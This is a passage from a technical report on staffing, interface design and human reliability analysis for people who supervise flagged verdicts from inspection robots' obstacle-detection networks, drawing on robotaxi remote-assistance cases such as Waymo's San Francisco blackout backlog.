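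The main benefit in these experiments matters little for the inspection robot's supervisor. A driver needs to be looking at the road before the request comes, but the supervisor's robot has already stopped and there is no deadline. The remaining question is whether the confidence measure helps the supervisor judge the picture.

### Numbers, grades, reasons and marked regions

Tatasciore and colleagues ran the closest test of that question, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), and the result was disappointing. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 percent of the time. About half of the students also saw the aid's confidence rating, which was either "highly" confident (90 percent) or "somewhat" confident (60 percent).

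Seeing the aid's confidence made no overall difference to the students' accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although they did use it. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they took longer and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

This is largely because advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still more likely to be right than wrong, so low confidence alone gives a person no reason to reject it. In McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment, pilots had to decide how to respond to ice on the aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time, and pilots who saw the confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only the overall reliability. Many reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which usually worked but meant they also rejected it when it was right.

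A flagged "path clear" verdict resembles the students' case, because it is still right 85 percent of the time. The number only tells the supervisor that the picture deserves a look, which was already clear from the request. Presenting the number differently is unlikely to make it more useful. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, people used an aid to judge whether blue or orange dots were more common, and they used it no better when it gave a rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, or a percentage.

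Wiczorek and Manzey found that people performed better with three-level alarms, such as "ok", "potentially too high" and "too high", than with two-level ones. Their participants had a second task, and Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people may depend more on such cues. The robots' monitor could produce two grades of alarm by separately marking the verdicts it would flag even at the 1 percent false-alarm setting.

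| Grade | Requests per shift | Real obstacles | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong warning | 172 | 73 | 42% |
| Weak warning | 413 | 17 | 4% |

The strong warnings are now believable, and the supervisor can take more time over them. But if supervisors turn the grades into a rule, as the pilots did, and release every robot with a weak warning, they miss 17 obstacles a shift. A site that introduces grades should therefore count wrong releases separately for each grade.

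Giving reasons worked better than giving confidence. When Tatasciore and colleagues also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account, students got better at separating right advice from wrong (*d* of 0.3 to 0.4), decided faster and reported less workload. However, nearly all the improvement came from accepting more of the right advice. Students caught no more of the wrong advice and became more inclined to agree, so the improvement is less useful to a supervisor whose job is to catch wrong verdicts. Faulty explanations also lowered people's ratings of a car's driving in a simulated-driving experiment with 232 participants, although the driving was identical.

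A highlighted region shows the supervisor where to look, and two online experiments with 280 and 238 people found that colour conveyed uncertainty best. In obstacle detection, however, the network cannot highlight an object it did not detect. A yellow patch around a harmless stain might draw the supervisor's attention away from a missed pipe beside it. Where possible, the highlight should be based on a different source, such as the direction in which the range sensor detects an object.

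### What the British regulator expects on the screen

ONR's interface guide, NS-TAST-GD-059, sets out what its inspectors may look for in an assistive system. The examples on the right are illustrative.

| ONR's expectation | On the supervisor's screen |
|---|---|
| A clear, unambiguous signal when performance leaves its preset limits and a person must act | "Robot 4 has stopped and needs an answer" |
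| The selected option, the rejected ones, and how strongly the system favours each | Path clear 0.71, obstacle 0.27, person 0.02 |
| Any uncertainty, such as a sensor that is offline, and how new data might change the recommendation | "No range reading since 10:42. A reading would show whether the dark patch has height" |
| A way to examine the data behind the recommendation | The full picture, and the last one from the same spot |
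| A way to choose differently, without pressure to agree | "Release", "Back up" and "Send someone" as buttons of equal size |
| Failures that the user can see, with their effect on the work | "Camera 2 has failed. Robot 4 can reverse but not go forward" |

Showing all of these at once would fill the screen, and 585 crowded screens a shift would themselves burden the supervisor. The guide recommends feedback that is timely, usable and useful, which would allow the screen to show the picture and the reason first and the rest on demand. It also recommends cues that combine several senses, used sparingly so that they stay effective. A sound with every request would go off more than once a minute, so the site could reserve sound for robots that have stopped somewhere awkward, such as the doorway of an escape route.

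Handback, when a person returns control to the robot, needs its own display. After someone has manually driven a robot around a cable tray, the robot may have lost its position or still be using an old image. The screen should list what automatic driving needs, such as a fresh image, a valid position and a working range sensor, and keep the handback button inactive until all of these are available. It should also show the first planned movement, so that it doesn't surprise anyone standing beside the robot.

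### Wording the question

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center built a workplace for people who assist automated vehicles remotely. In one scenario, a vehicle stops and requests help because it has mistaken a puddle reflecting the surrounding buildings for an obstacle. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested the workplace with 34 people who had engineering or similar qualifications. The participants understood the situations well enough and resolved them quickly, even while doing a memory task. The study did not compare the workplace with another design, so the results do not show which features helped.

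The timing of a request can matter as much as its content. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, remote operators saw the probability that each vehicle would need their help and a timer for vehicles that had stopped. A visual alert 10 seconds after a vehicle stopped reduced unnecessary interventions. Knowing that the vehicle had been stopped that long apparently gave operators information that the probability had not.

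The simplest question to ask the supervisor about the puddle, or the inspection robot's wet floor, is "Is the path clear? Yes or no". It leaves out almost everything the machine recorded, including what the network classified the dark patch as, which check raised the flag, whether another sensor disagreed and how old the picture is. "Yes" is the right answer to 85 percent of the requests and gets the robot moving, which tempts a tired supervisor to press it even when it's wrong. A supervisor who can't tell whether the path is clear has no way to say so.

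A better request might read: "The camera shows a clear path, but the range sensor reports something 1.1 metres ahead. What is in the marked area?" The supervisor could answer "nothing", "water", "an object" or "can't tell". The supervisor has to look at the picture to name what is there, and each answer can lead to a different action. "Water" could send the robot round the patch, and "can't tell" could make it switch on a lamp and take another picture. Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) tried a similarly narrow request in *Can you rely on me?*, a simulator study with 49 participants. The car displayed its intended decision and its confidence, and participants could help by giving input about a pedestrian whose behaviour it could not predict.

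The order of the information is harder to settle. ONR wants the system's preferred option on the screen, but a supervisor who sees "path clear, 0.71" first may look for reasons to agree. In *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025) observe that people misjudge when to accept a recommendation, so a person and an AI system together rarely outperform the better of the two working alone. They studied an alternative with 100 participants, in which the person's or the machine's judgement is used, depending on which was made with higher confidence.

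That rule would be risky for releasing a stopped robot. A network that is 97 percent confident an object is a reflection would overrule a supervisor who is 80 percent sure it is a pipe. But the site could borrow part of the idea by asking for the supervisor's answer before showing the network's. If the two disagree, the robot stays where it is and the supervisor looks again with all the data on the screen. The site can test this order by adding pictures with known obstacles to the requests and comparing how often supervisors release the robot when they answer first and when they see the network's answer first.

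## Deciding how many supervisors are needed and what they must know

One supervisor cannot keep up with the robots' 585 requests a shift. Two could keep up on average, but requests arrive irregularly, so sometimes both would be idle and sometimes several robots would be waiting. The number of supervisors therefore depends on how long the site will let a robot wait.

### From requests to waiting times

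The load on the supervisors is the request rate multiplied by the average handling time:

load = (585 requests / 480 minutes) × 1 minute = 1.22

The requests amount to 1.22 people's work. Queueing theory converts this load into waiting times. The standard formula, Erlang C, dates from the early telephone exchanges. For a load *a* and *c* supervisors, the share of requests that have to wait is

*P* = *W* / (*W* + *S*)

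where *W* = (*a*ᶜ / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *S* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … up to the term with the power *c* − 1. With two supervisors, *W* is 1.90 and *S* is 2.22, so *P* is 1.90 / 4.12, or 46 percent. The average wait over all requests is *P* times the handling time, divided by (*c* − *a*).

| Supervisors | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests | Requests per shift that wait over 2 minutes |
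|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 46% | 35 s | 57 |
| 3 | 41% | 15% | 5 s | 2 |
| 4 | 30% | 4% | 1 s | Fewer than 1 |

A waiting robot is safe, so two supervisors might be enough if they only had to answer requests. But if one of them spends half an hour driving a stuck robot out of a corridor, the other has too much work for one person. With three on duty, the other two can still keep up.

Two of the formula's assumptions make it overstate the waits here. It assumes that handling times vary widely, but if every request took exactly one minute, the average wait would be about half as long. It also assumes an unlimited supply of robots, but a stopped robot sends no new requests. A third assumption, that requests arrive independently, can make it understate the waits by much more.

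### Smoke in the corridors

Suppose smoke triples the monitor's false-alarm rate to 15 percent. The robots then send 1,575 requests a shift, a load of 3.28. Three supervisors can answer at most 1,440, so the robots spend more of the shift standing still and the inspection falls behind. Even with four supervisors, 63 percent of requests wait, and the average wait across all requests is 53 seconds. The site would need six supervisors to bring the share that waits back to 14 percent, about the same as with three in clear air.

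This calculation assumes more frequent requests but still treats them as independent. Real smoke can reach several robots at once. If all ten send a request at the same moment, three supervisors answer them three at a time. The last robot waits 3 minutes and the average wait is 72 seconds, compared with 5 seconds in the table. Hiring enough supervisors for such moments would leave most of them idle on ordinary days.

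### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later, reported that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

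Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The first lights failed around noon, but there was no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96 percent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo noted that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic.

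Planners would have had little warning from the average load. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a half-minute request, and the requests had arrived evenly over six hours, they would have kept about ten agents busy. Waymo reported about 70 on duty two months later. The real requests must have come in bunches, taken longer than usual or competed with other work.

The queue also slowed the emergency services. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending a service evidently does not clear the streets at once, so the decision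 to suspend has to come while the queue is still short.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". That seems fair, although the design contributed by making cars wait for an answer. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were blocking others, and remote assistance may struggle to clear such a jam if it treats each car as independent.

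Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The second change means that cars in a regionwide outage need not contact an agent at dark signals at all, its director of product management told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This reduces agents' workload far more than extra staff could. But it also in effect moves the monitor's threshold, removing a human check when the streets are least normal. Waymo should therefore test the new setting at dark intersections with heavy traffic and police directing cars by hand.

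The inspection site has similar options. Its software already closes a corridor after too many flags, which replaces dozens of requests with one decision. It could also put any robot blocking an escape route first in the queue, and send some robots back to their chargers when the queue passes a set length. Zoox, another robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can put fewer cars on the road, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre.

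### Sharing supervisors between sites

One team that serves several sites needs fewer people than a separate team at each site. If three plants each have ten robots and three supervisors, 15 percent of requests wait. If the plants share one queue, seven supervisors can replace the nine, and only 9 percent of requests wait. A supervisor who would have been idle at one plant can answer a robot at another.

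In *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) studied the same effect for cars joining motorway traffic. They reconstructed one day's traffic in three neighbouring Californian counties with 1,097 merge points. A remote person had to watch a self-driving car merge only if that car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within 5 seconds.

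When self-driving cars made up a quarter of traffic, Los Angeles County needed a daily average of 8 supervisors, but 32 at the busiest moment. Assigning one supervisor to each car would have required 5,067. Cars that shared their plans and made room for one another reduced the peak by up to 43 percent, depending on the county and the number of such cars. Combining the three counties' teams further reduced the number of supervisors needed, and the reduction grew as the required reliability rose.

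Merging cars cannot wait in a queue, so Hickert and colleagues used a different formula, Erlang B, which gives the share of requests that arrive when every supervisor is busy and go unanswered. For the inspection robots with three supervisors, that share would be 9 percent. A site should use Erlang B instead of Erlang C where a machine can't wait safely.

The staffing estimates leave out breaks and the time people need between tasks. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, and pooling supervisors helps least when that assumption fails. Smoke at one plant leaves the other two teams free to help, but a faulty software update would affect all three plants at once. If companies pooled their supervisors, the supervisors would also have to know how each company's learned component fails.

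### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American self-driving companies how they use remote staff. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, along with the companies' letters, including Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get human help.

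Without that figure, nobody outside a company can check its staffing. According to Waymo's letter, about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. But some of those vehicles are charging or parked, and the ratio does not show how much work each vehicle creates. At a San Francisco hearing in March, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

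The number of agents needed depends heavily on how often cars request help. Hickert and colleagues cite an older press report that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, needed a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. At one request every 5 miles, they would send 79 requests a minute, and 70 agents could keep up only if each request took less than 53 seconds. At a tenth of that rate, the same 70 agents could easily keep up on an ordinary day.

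May Mobility, which operates driverless vans, defended its refusal by arguing that the numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo called them trade secrets and added that raw counts are not very informative, since its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. Its point about raw counts has some merit, because a request the car resolves itself may take up nobody's time. But Waymo also told the state commission that its cars wait for an answer at dark traffic signals. An assessor therefore needs separate counts for requests that make a machine wait and requests that do not, with handling times for each.

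Staffing formulas count the people needed at desks at any one time, but a site has to employ more than that. May Mobility's remote staff work from 9:45 to 18:00 with 80 minutes of breaks, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes at the desk. If the inspection site adopted those hours, it would need about 15 people working five days a week to keep three desks occupied day and night, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, uses 12-hour shifts. Neither company's letter includes error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether longer shifts lead to more errors.

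### Delay on the connection

Markey's office also asked how long information takes to travel between a vehicle and its remote staff. The answers below are one-way times.

| Company | Usual delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 | No |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 back | Not given | No |
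| Nuro | 200 | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not given | Only to nudge a stopped car off a fast road, at 2 miles per hour |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 | No |

The report treats these delays as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It says nobody has found the equivalent limit for giving advice. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also distinguishes driving from advising. It defines a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving in real time, and a remote assistant as someone who gives information or advice.

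When a remote agent advises a car, the connection usually causes the smaller part of the delay. A robotaxi at 50 kilometres an hour covers 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, but 70 metres while an agent spends 5 seconds looking at the picture. The extra tenth of a second from Waymo's overseas centres matters much less than the queue or whether the car checks an answer against its current surroundings before acting on it. All seven companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

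With a 300-millisecond delay, a remotely driven car going 10 miles per hour travels 1.3 metres before the driver sees what is in front of it. Tesla, which allows remote driving at that speed, gave no figure for its delay.

### Ratios in law

An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have required one remote person for every three vehicles. An amendment recorded by the California Legislature changed this to one for every five. For its whole fleet, Waymo would need about 1,000 people on duty under the first ratio and 600 under the second, instead of 70. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often vehicles need help.

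The inspection robot example supports that objection. One supervisor for every five robots would give the plant two supervisors. In clear air, 46 percent of requests would wait, and in smoke the same ratio would leave the supervisors unable to keep up. But a fixed ratio is easy to inspect, and no one could enforce a rule based on request rates while companies keep those rates secret.

The legislature dropped the ratio. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This requirement focuses on peak demand, which is when the San Francisco failure occurred. However, capacity to connect 500 cars is of little use if only 70 people are there to answer, so regulators will have to ask about staffing as well as capacity. During a fleetwide failure, companies must also tell local authorities where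 their vehicles are and send technicians to those that remote staff can't recover.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) notes that, since July 2026, a separate rule has required a remote human operator to answer the emergency hotline within 30 seconds. Companies will need to staff that line separately or let its calls interrupt other work, because a blackout increases hotline calls and other work at the same time.

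California's motor vehicle department took a different approach in the regulations it adopted in April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*). A company that wants to test or deploy driverless cars must describe in its safety case what triggers a request, how quickly people respond, the average and maximum delays, and how it trains remote staff. These are most of the inputs for a staffing calculation. In Washington, DC, a revised bill from November 2026 would let a city department set ratios, limit remote operators' hours and require driving licences (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*).

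### What supervisors must know

Supervisors need to know how the learned component fails, as well as how to operate the controls. The table lists what they might need to know in the disused plant, with a test for each item.

| What the supervisor must know | How the site can test it |
|---|---|
| Which conditions mislead the network, such as reflections on wet floors | Mix pictures of known obstacles in those conditions into the requests, and count wrong releases |
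| What the confidence figure means, and where it is unreliable | Show "path clear, 0.97" from a corridor with a failed lamp, and ask what to do |
| Which failures never produce a request | Ask how anyone would find out about a wrong verdict that the monitor accepted |
| What the robot does after each answer | Ask for the robot's next movement before the supervisor presses the button |
| When to decline to judge | Include pictures too dark for anyone to interpret, and accept only "can't tell" |

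The training described in the companies' letters covers some of this. Waymo teaches the concepts and capabilities of its driving system, replays recorded events in a simulator and certifies agents separately for each type of request. Motional's programme lasts about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course and supervised work. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into new simulator exercises, a good way to keep training close to the component's actual failures.

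Performance measures can undo such training. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long each request takes to resolve. In the plant, a supervisor who released every robot without looking would be right 85 percent of the time and faster than anyone else. The site should therefore score supervisors separately on the cases where the obstacle is real, and should not reward speed when the robot has stopped in a safe place.

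Qualifications should also expire when engineers retrain the network, because a supervisor who has learned to distrust it on wet floors may then be watching for the wrong errors. Waymo recertifies all its agents every six months, and Zoox gives extra training when its tools change or its service area grows. A site could requalify supervisors for each new version of the network as well, showing them examples of its errors from the latest tests before it goes into use.

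### The dispute over driving licences

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Markey's office found that no other company has a substantial share of remote staff without US licences, and argued that foreign licences are no substitute because road rules differ. Waymo replied that it trains these agents in local road rules and checks their driving records. It also said that only staff in the United States handle the most complex events, such as collisions.

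In line with the senator's position, the new California law requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. The law's summary does not extend these requirements to people who only give advice, so Waymo's arrangement can apparently continue.

A licence from either country is indirect evidence of an agent's competence. It shows that someone once passed a test of driving and road rules, while an agent has to interpret camera images for a machine that may have misread them. Testing every agent on the local rules that come up in requests, such as when to stop for a school bus, would give better evidence.

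### Skills that supervisors rarely use

Supervisors in the plant judge pictures all day but rarely drive a stuck robot out by hand. If a robot gets stuck once every two weeks and the site's 15 people take turns, each of them does a recovery about once in 30 weeks. Hiring more supervisors shortens the queue but gives each one less practice at recoveries.

Supervisors may be able to practice some emergency skills only in a simulator. Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, for example, had never been used outside training when the company wrote to Markey.

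Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reported in 2014 that the pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills despite a lack of practice. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and noticing a failed instrument. If the same is true of people who supervise robots, refresher training that covers only steering round obstacles would exercise the skill they forget least. The training should also include a robot that has lost its position and a camera that has frozen.

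Waymo's letter gives no evidence for its six-month interval. A site can find a suitable interval by testing people at the start of each refresher, before they practise. If they recover the simulated robot as well as they did at the end of the last course, the interval is short enough. If many of them fail, the site should shorten the interval or give the task to a few people who practise it often.

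### Requirements in other industries

German law requires higher formal qualifications than the American companies do. Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles required the technical supervisor, who can approve a vehicle's proposed manoeuvres or shut it down remotely, to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field. An engineering degree may make it easier to understand why a sensor failed, but it does not show how well someone judges an image after three hours of handling requests.

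The International Maritime Organization's work on autonomous ships has kept a human master responsible for each ship, though the master may be ashore. This settles who is accountable but not how many ships one person can supervise.

A simulator trial, as used in nuclear regulation, could answer that question more directly. US rules normally set the minimum number of licensed operators by the number of reactors and control rooms. NuScale, which designs small reactors, wanted three operators to run up to 12 of them from one control room, and the NRC approved this after the company tested crews in a simulator under demanding conditions. The inspection site could run a similar trial by replaying an hour of smoke to three supervisors, with ten robots sending requests, one robot stuck and a few real obstacles among the false alarms. It would record the waiting times and the wrong releases.

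## Estimating how often people and monitor together fail

Three supervisors can answer the ten robots' requests without much delay, but some of their answers will be wrong. If a supervisor mistakes a fallen pipe for a shadow and releases the robot, the monitor's alarm has not prevented the error. A safety case needs an estimate of how often this happens, to add to the ten wrong verdicts per shift that the monitor never flags. Human reliability analysis produces such estimates by assigning probabilities to human errors, much as engineers assign them to failures of pumps and valves.

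### From a task to a probability

Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out the method that much of the field still follows, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Condensed, the procedure is:

1. Break the task down into single actions, and describe the people and their working conditions.
2. Find the errors someone could make in each action.
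3. Assign each error a probability, from records, experiments or judgement.
4. Adjust it for conditions such as stress or a poor display, and for the effect of earlier errors.
5. Combine the results, leaving out errors that somebody would notice and correct in time.

The handbook distinguishes five kinds of error. The examples below are illustrative.

| Kind of error | A supervisor answering a flagged robot | Result |
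|---|---|---|
| Omission | Never opens the request | The robot waits |
| Commission | Takes a pipe for a shadow and presses "release" | The robot drives towards the pipe |
| Wrong order | Releases the robot, then looks at the range reading | The robot may drive towards an obstacle |
| Unneeded action | Releases robot 5 while dealing with robot 4 | Robot 5 moves although nobody has looked |
| Wrong time | Answers after the scene has changed | The robot acts on an old answer |

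An operator's failure to act only causes a delay. Design can prevent some of the other errors, for instance with a release button that works only for the robot shown on the screen. The remaining error is that the operator misjudges the picture.

### Methods for people, and one for people with machines

An analyst using THERP draws a tree in which every action branches into success and failure, writes a probability on each branch, and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The THERP handbook's basic probability for omitting a step or doing it wrongly is 0.003.

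The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with its own error probability, and multiplies that probability by a factor for each "error-producing condition" that applies, from a list of 38. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) lists maximum factors ranging from about 17 for an unfamiliar task to about 1.2 for ill health.

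The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses SPAR-H to assess events at American reactors. The analyst first classifies a task as diagnosis, action or both, then rates conditions such as stress and available time. The analyst uses these ratings to calculate an adjusted probability of error, allows for dependence on earlier errors and checks the result against a minimum value.

These three methods assume that a person operates the equipment. Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh developed Human-System Interaction in Autonomy for autonomous ships, where the machine also has tasks. The analyst diagrams the sequence of events after something goes wrong, breaks down the tasks of the ship and the shore operator side by side, and marks each point where either needs something from the other. Ramos, Mosleh and others later extended the method to fleets of automated vehicles, including their remote operators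 and control centres.

Applying the method to the inspection robots would show that a supervisor can judge a picture correctly only if the robot has sent the right picture, in time, with a question that fits it. Analysts who start at the supervisor's screen could mistake a failure in any of these for human error. However, the method mainly helps to find failures, and their probabilities still have to come from another source.

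### HEART applied to a flagged picture

Judging a flagged picture is a routine, well-practised and quick task that needs little skill, for which HEART's original tables give an error probability of 0.02. Two conditions make it harder: supervisors feel pressed for time when other robots are waiting, and many of the pictures are poor. HEART gives the largest effect a condition can have, and the analyst judges what proportion of it applies:

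effect = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of time | 11 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Poor image (in HEART's terms, a low signal-to-noise ratio) | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The supervisor's error probability is then 0.02 × 2.0 × 1.9 = 0.076, or about one wrong release for every 13 real obstacles. Bell and Williams still put the effect of time pressure at a factor of about 11 after reviewing thirty years of research.

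The proportions are the weak point of this estimate. They are low here because there is no deadline once the robot has stopped and most pictures are legible, but another analyst could reasonably choose 0.2 for both and get 0.17. Choosing 0.5 for both gives 0.66, and applying both conditions in full gives 2.2, which is impossible for a probability.

Bell and Williams propose adding to the list two conditions that can matter as much, distraction (a factor of up to 4) and time of day. People are most reliable at about four in the afternoon and least reliable at about three in the morning, with a factor of 2.4 between them. If 0.076 is right for the afternoon, the figure for three in the morning is 0.18, so a site that runs its robots at night needs a separate estimate for those hours.

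SPAR-H gives a similar answer. Its usual error probabilities are 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, and a poor display multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10, for a total of 0.101. The agreement is partly luck, because SPAR-H offers only a few fixed ratings while HEART uses a sliding proportion. An analyst who also rated the time as barely adequate would multiply by another 10.

### Adding the monitor's misses

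Of the 100 wrong "path clear" verdicts in a shift, the monitor misses 10 and sends 90 to a supervisor. The number the robots act on is

10 + 90 × 0.076 = 16.8

or about 17 in every 10,000 verdicts, compared with 100 if there were no monitor. HEART's range for this type of task, 0.007 to 0.045 before adjustment, gives a total between 12 and 25. Most of these errors would end in a light touch on the bumper, so the figure is a rate of wrong moves and not of harm.

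The sum also affects the choice of threshold. At the stricter setting, with a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the monitor misses only 5 wrong verdicts, but the supervisors get 1,085 requests instead of 585. If they stay as accurate as before, the total falls from 17 to 12. But they will probably be more rushed, and if the proportion for time shortage rises from 0.1 to 0.5, their error probability becomes 0.23 and the total rises to 27. The stricter setting is no longer better once the time-shortage proportion passes about 0.23, so a site that tightens its monitor without adding staff may make the robots less safe.

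### When the supervisor sees what the network saw

The calculation so far assumes that a supervisor is no more likely to err on pictures the network has misread than on other pictures of obstacles. That is doubtful, because the supervisor sees the same picture. Dim light that hid a cable tray from the network may hide it from a person too. A monitor that relies on confidence also tends to flag ambiguous pictures, which people find hard, and to let through confident mistakes that a person might recognise at once.

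THERP has formulas for errors linked in this way. They take *k*, the probability of the second error on its own, and give its probability once the first error has happened.

| Dependence | Formula | Supervisor's error probability | Wrong releases per shift | Total wrong moves per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.076 | 7 | 17 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 0.12 | 11 | 21 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 0.21 | 19 | 29 |
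| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 0.54 | 48 | 58 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 90 | 100 |

At high dependence, supervisors release more than half of the robots that have a real obstacle in front of them.

Swain and Guttmann wrote these formulas for successive human tasks, so applying them to a person and a monitor goes beyond their original purpose. A worked example in their handbook assumes that equipment failures and human errors are independent. The shared picture is a good reason to drop that assumption, but it is not enough to determine which level of dependence to use.

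The choice of dependence level affects the result more than the rest of the calculation does. When *k* is small, the three middle formulas give about 5, 15 and 50 percent almost regardless of its value, as Swain and Guttmann intended. For example, the HEART estimate already includes a factor for poor images, so adding dependence may count their effect twice. Removing that factor lowers *k* to 0.04 but reduces the total at high dependence only from 58 to 57.

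The percentages are also not based on measurements. Swain and Guttmann first tried placing the levels at roughly 25, 50 and 75 percent, but dropped this because the jump from zero to low dependence seemed much too large. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double errors look unrealistically rare. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values have no documented technical basis, that the handbook recommended revising them, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

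Yang and Park estimated dependence from experiments instead. Rearranged, their formula is

degree of dependence = (*c* − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

where *c* is the observed share of second actions that failed after the first had failed. They applied it to students starting up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they list, dependence ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's "moderate" level of 14 percent. This is thin evidence, since each pair had only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 runs. Every listed pair also had at least one double failure, which may tilt the sample towards high values. The researchers used students because professional operators hardly ever made mistakes on so simple a simulator.

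An inspection site can get a better estimate of dependence from its own pictures. Suppose supervisors judge two sets of obstacle pictures before the robots go into service. They wrongly release 7.6 percent of the obstacles that the network recognised and 21 of the 100 that it missed. The degree of dependence is then (0.21 − 0.076) / (1 − 0.076), or 14.5 percent, which is close to THERP's moderate level. With only 100 pictures in the second set, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 23 percent, but even the top of that range is below high dependence.

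### Whether a second look helps

Swain and Guttmann expect dependence to grow when two tasks are close together in time and space, serve the same function, and are done by people with similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure which level of dependence applies should assume the higher one. The handbook's example is a man checking his own tax return. If he adds the same column again in the same direction, he is likely to repeat his mistake. Adding it from the bottom up is a better check, and doing it afresh the next day is better still. But if he has misunderstood an ambiguous instruction, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day.

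A dim picture, like an ambiguous instruction, can lead two people to make the same mistake. Suppose two supervisors must agree before a robot moves, and each would wrongly release 7.6 percent of the robots facing an obstacle. If their errors were independent, the 90 flagged obstacles per shift would lead to one wrong release every two shifts instead of seven per shift. With high dependence between their errors, there would still be almost four per shift, and the second opinions would take another 585 minutes of supervisor time. A lamp on the robot or a picture from another angle would probably prevent more wrong releases than a second supervisor, because it changes what the supervisor sees.

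Yang and Park found some support for this. In their regression, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the operator performed the two actions in different parts of the display. The result is preliminary and covers only cases where the same person performed both actions.

### Errors made before the shift starts

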